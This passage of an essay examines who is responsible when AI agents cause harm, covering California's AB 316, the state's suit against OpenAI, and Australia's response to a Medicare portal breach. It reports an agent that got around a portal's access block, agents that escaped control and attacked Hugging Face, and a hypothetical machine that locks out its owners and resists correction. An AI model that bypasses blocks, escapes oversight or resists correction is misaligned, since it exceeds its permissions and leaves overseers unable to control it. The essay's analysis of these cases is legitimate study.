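The objection that AI agents can't suffer is probably the weakest of these. A woman who felt no distress but fully understood why it was wrong to cheat her neighbour could still deserve blame for doing so. People also hold companies to account even though companies can't suffer, but companies do have money to lose and employees who mind losing it.

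The objection about understanding is harder to answer. A model trained on human writing could learn the right words about guilt without understanding them, so the words alone are poor evidence of understanding. It is also unclear what we would blame. Most of the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, and we could count those copies as many culprits or as one.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

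Companies have already tried to blame their software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence, but California still ruled it out.

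California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether other people or companies were at fault. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence.

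So a company can no longer argue that the AI did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is Matthias's argument. Biological agency also seems irrelevant to the first defence, because the law defines AI broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. A machine that met all of the Nobles' conditions would probably still fit this definition, so its maker couldn't use its independence as an excuse.

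### The suit over Hugging Face

Foreseeability is also central to the case California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive when trying to complete a task, left out or removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

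Both descriptions could be accurate. If a dog gets out through a broken fence and bites a child, nobody directed it to, but an owner who knew about the fence and the dog's temper could have foreseen the bite.

The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but if every major lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

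The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court treated each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Treating each misled customer as a violation could produce a far larger sum. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

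### Tracing responsibility for the Medicare breach

Australia faced a simpler case, involving one agent and an ordinary task. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

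OpenAI is responsible for training a model that responded to a refusal by trying to get around it. How much blame it deserves depends on what it knew in June about how the model tended to behave, which isn't clear from the public accounts.

OpenAI was also the operator, since it ran the agent and connected it to the internet. It says it learned of the breach only in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. The delay is the easiest part of the case to blame somebody for, because even if nobody could have foreseen the breach, OpenAI had complete control over how quickly it reported it.

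Responsibility would be more divided with a different operator. Suppose a small consultancy had paid to use the same model and asked it for spending figures. The consultancy would have had little reason to expect a break-in, so most of the blame would stay with the developer. If an employee had watched the agent probe the portal for weaknesses and let it continue, the consultancy would deserve a good deal of blame too.

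The agent itself caused the breach, and it could have reported that the figures weren't available. On List's account of free will, it may have chosen to break in. But there is no evidence that it understood why this was wrong, and nobody could ask it to explain itself at the time because nobody had noticed the break-in. It seems to meet Moruzzi's condition about causation and perhaps the one about control, but not the others.

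Criminal law deals with this case less easily. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," the AI researcher Toby Walsh says in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But hacking offences usually require intent. OpenAI says it didn't intend the breach, and prosecutors can't charge software. The government set up a taskforce to check whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but officials told the broadcaster ABC that this looked unlikely. This may be the clearest real example of a responsibility gap, because there may be no one who is criminally liable for an act that would be a crime if a person did it.

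In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One of them is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. British law already treats companies whose staff pay bribes in much the same way. Australian prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm, or decide whether the model was an agent.

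The Australian government also wants mandatory breach reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

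### Making an AI system a legal person

A legislature could instead make the AI system itself liable by giving it legal personhood. Bertolini and Episcopo find nothing in the nature of today's AI that would require this, but they think a limited form might be useful in some cases, for instance to set aside money to pay for the harm a particular kind of robot does. Such a robot would be a legal person in the way a company is, which would not imply that it had a mind or moral status.

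Few lawmakers have shown much enthusiasm for giving AI legal personhood. The European Parliament once urged the European Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, but the idea was never adopted, and Parliament seems to have rejected it in its own proposal of October 2020. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024.

American courts have also refused to recognise an AI system as an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright of a picture with his "Creativity Machine" listed as its sole author, and lost on appeal in 2025. Moruzzi argues that the requirement for a human author stands in for abilities such as intention and control. If so, a machine that acquired those abilities would have a better claim to authorship.

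Legal personhood could make AI more dangerous by weakening companies' incentive to be careful. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a $2 million safety programme would remove the risk. A company liable for the damage can expect to lose $5 million without the programme, so it will pay for the programme. If only the AI system is liable, and the company has given it $1 million, the company can expect to lose $100,000 and will save money by skipping the programme. Legislators could fix this by requiring a much larger fund or by keeping the company liable as well. But if the company remains fully liable, it is hard to see what personhood adds.

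### Whether a responsible machine would be safer

A machine that really was a responsible agent would have an advantage over Russell's coffee robot, which responds to an objection only if it affects the coffee. If an engineer told a responsible machine that its plan would cut off a hospital's electricity, the machine could see that as a reason to stop. It might also refuse to help a criminal. But most people who commit terrible crimes are responsible agents too, so the ability to understand right and wrong doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

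The Nobles think such a machine would also need causal independence and purposes of its own, which would probably make it harder to correct. It might resist correction because it sincerely believed it was right. For instance, it might lock its owners out of a power station after wrongly concluding that they were about to cause a disaster. Moral understanding would by itself make a machine somewhat safer, but the independence that came with it could easily outweigh the benefit. People might also supervise the machine less closely because they trusted its judgement.

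The Nobles add that creating artificial agents would raise the question of how we ought to treat them. Philosophers call something a *moral patient* if others can have moral duties towards it. The bear is a moral patient because it would be wrong to torture it for fun, although it has no duties to the campers. Formosa and colleagues suggest that an unconscious machine could have duties to us while we had none to it, if being a moral patient requires consciousness and being a limited moral agent doesn't. We could then blame the machine for fraud and delete it without wronging it.

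Some people think that only a conscious being can deserve blame. On their view, any machine that we could properly blame would be conscious, so we could probably wrong it too. We would then need a justification for switching it off, changing its values or running thousands of copies of it through unpleasant tests, which are among the main ways developers try to keep AI safe.

Biological agency probably wouldn't be enough to give a machine such a claim on us. Bacteria have it, and we don't think it's wrong to kill them with antibiotics. A machine that might be conscious is a harder case. Some philosophers recommend treating it well as a precaution, but that is also risky, because people who suspected that a machine had a right to keep running might hesitate to switch it off while it was doing harm.
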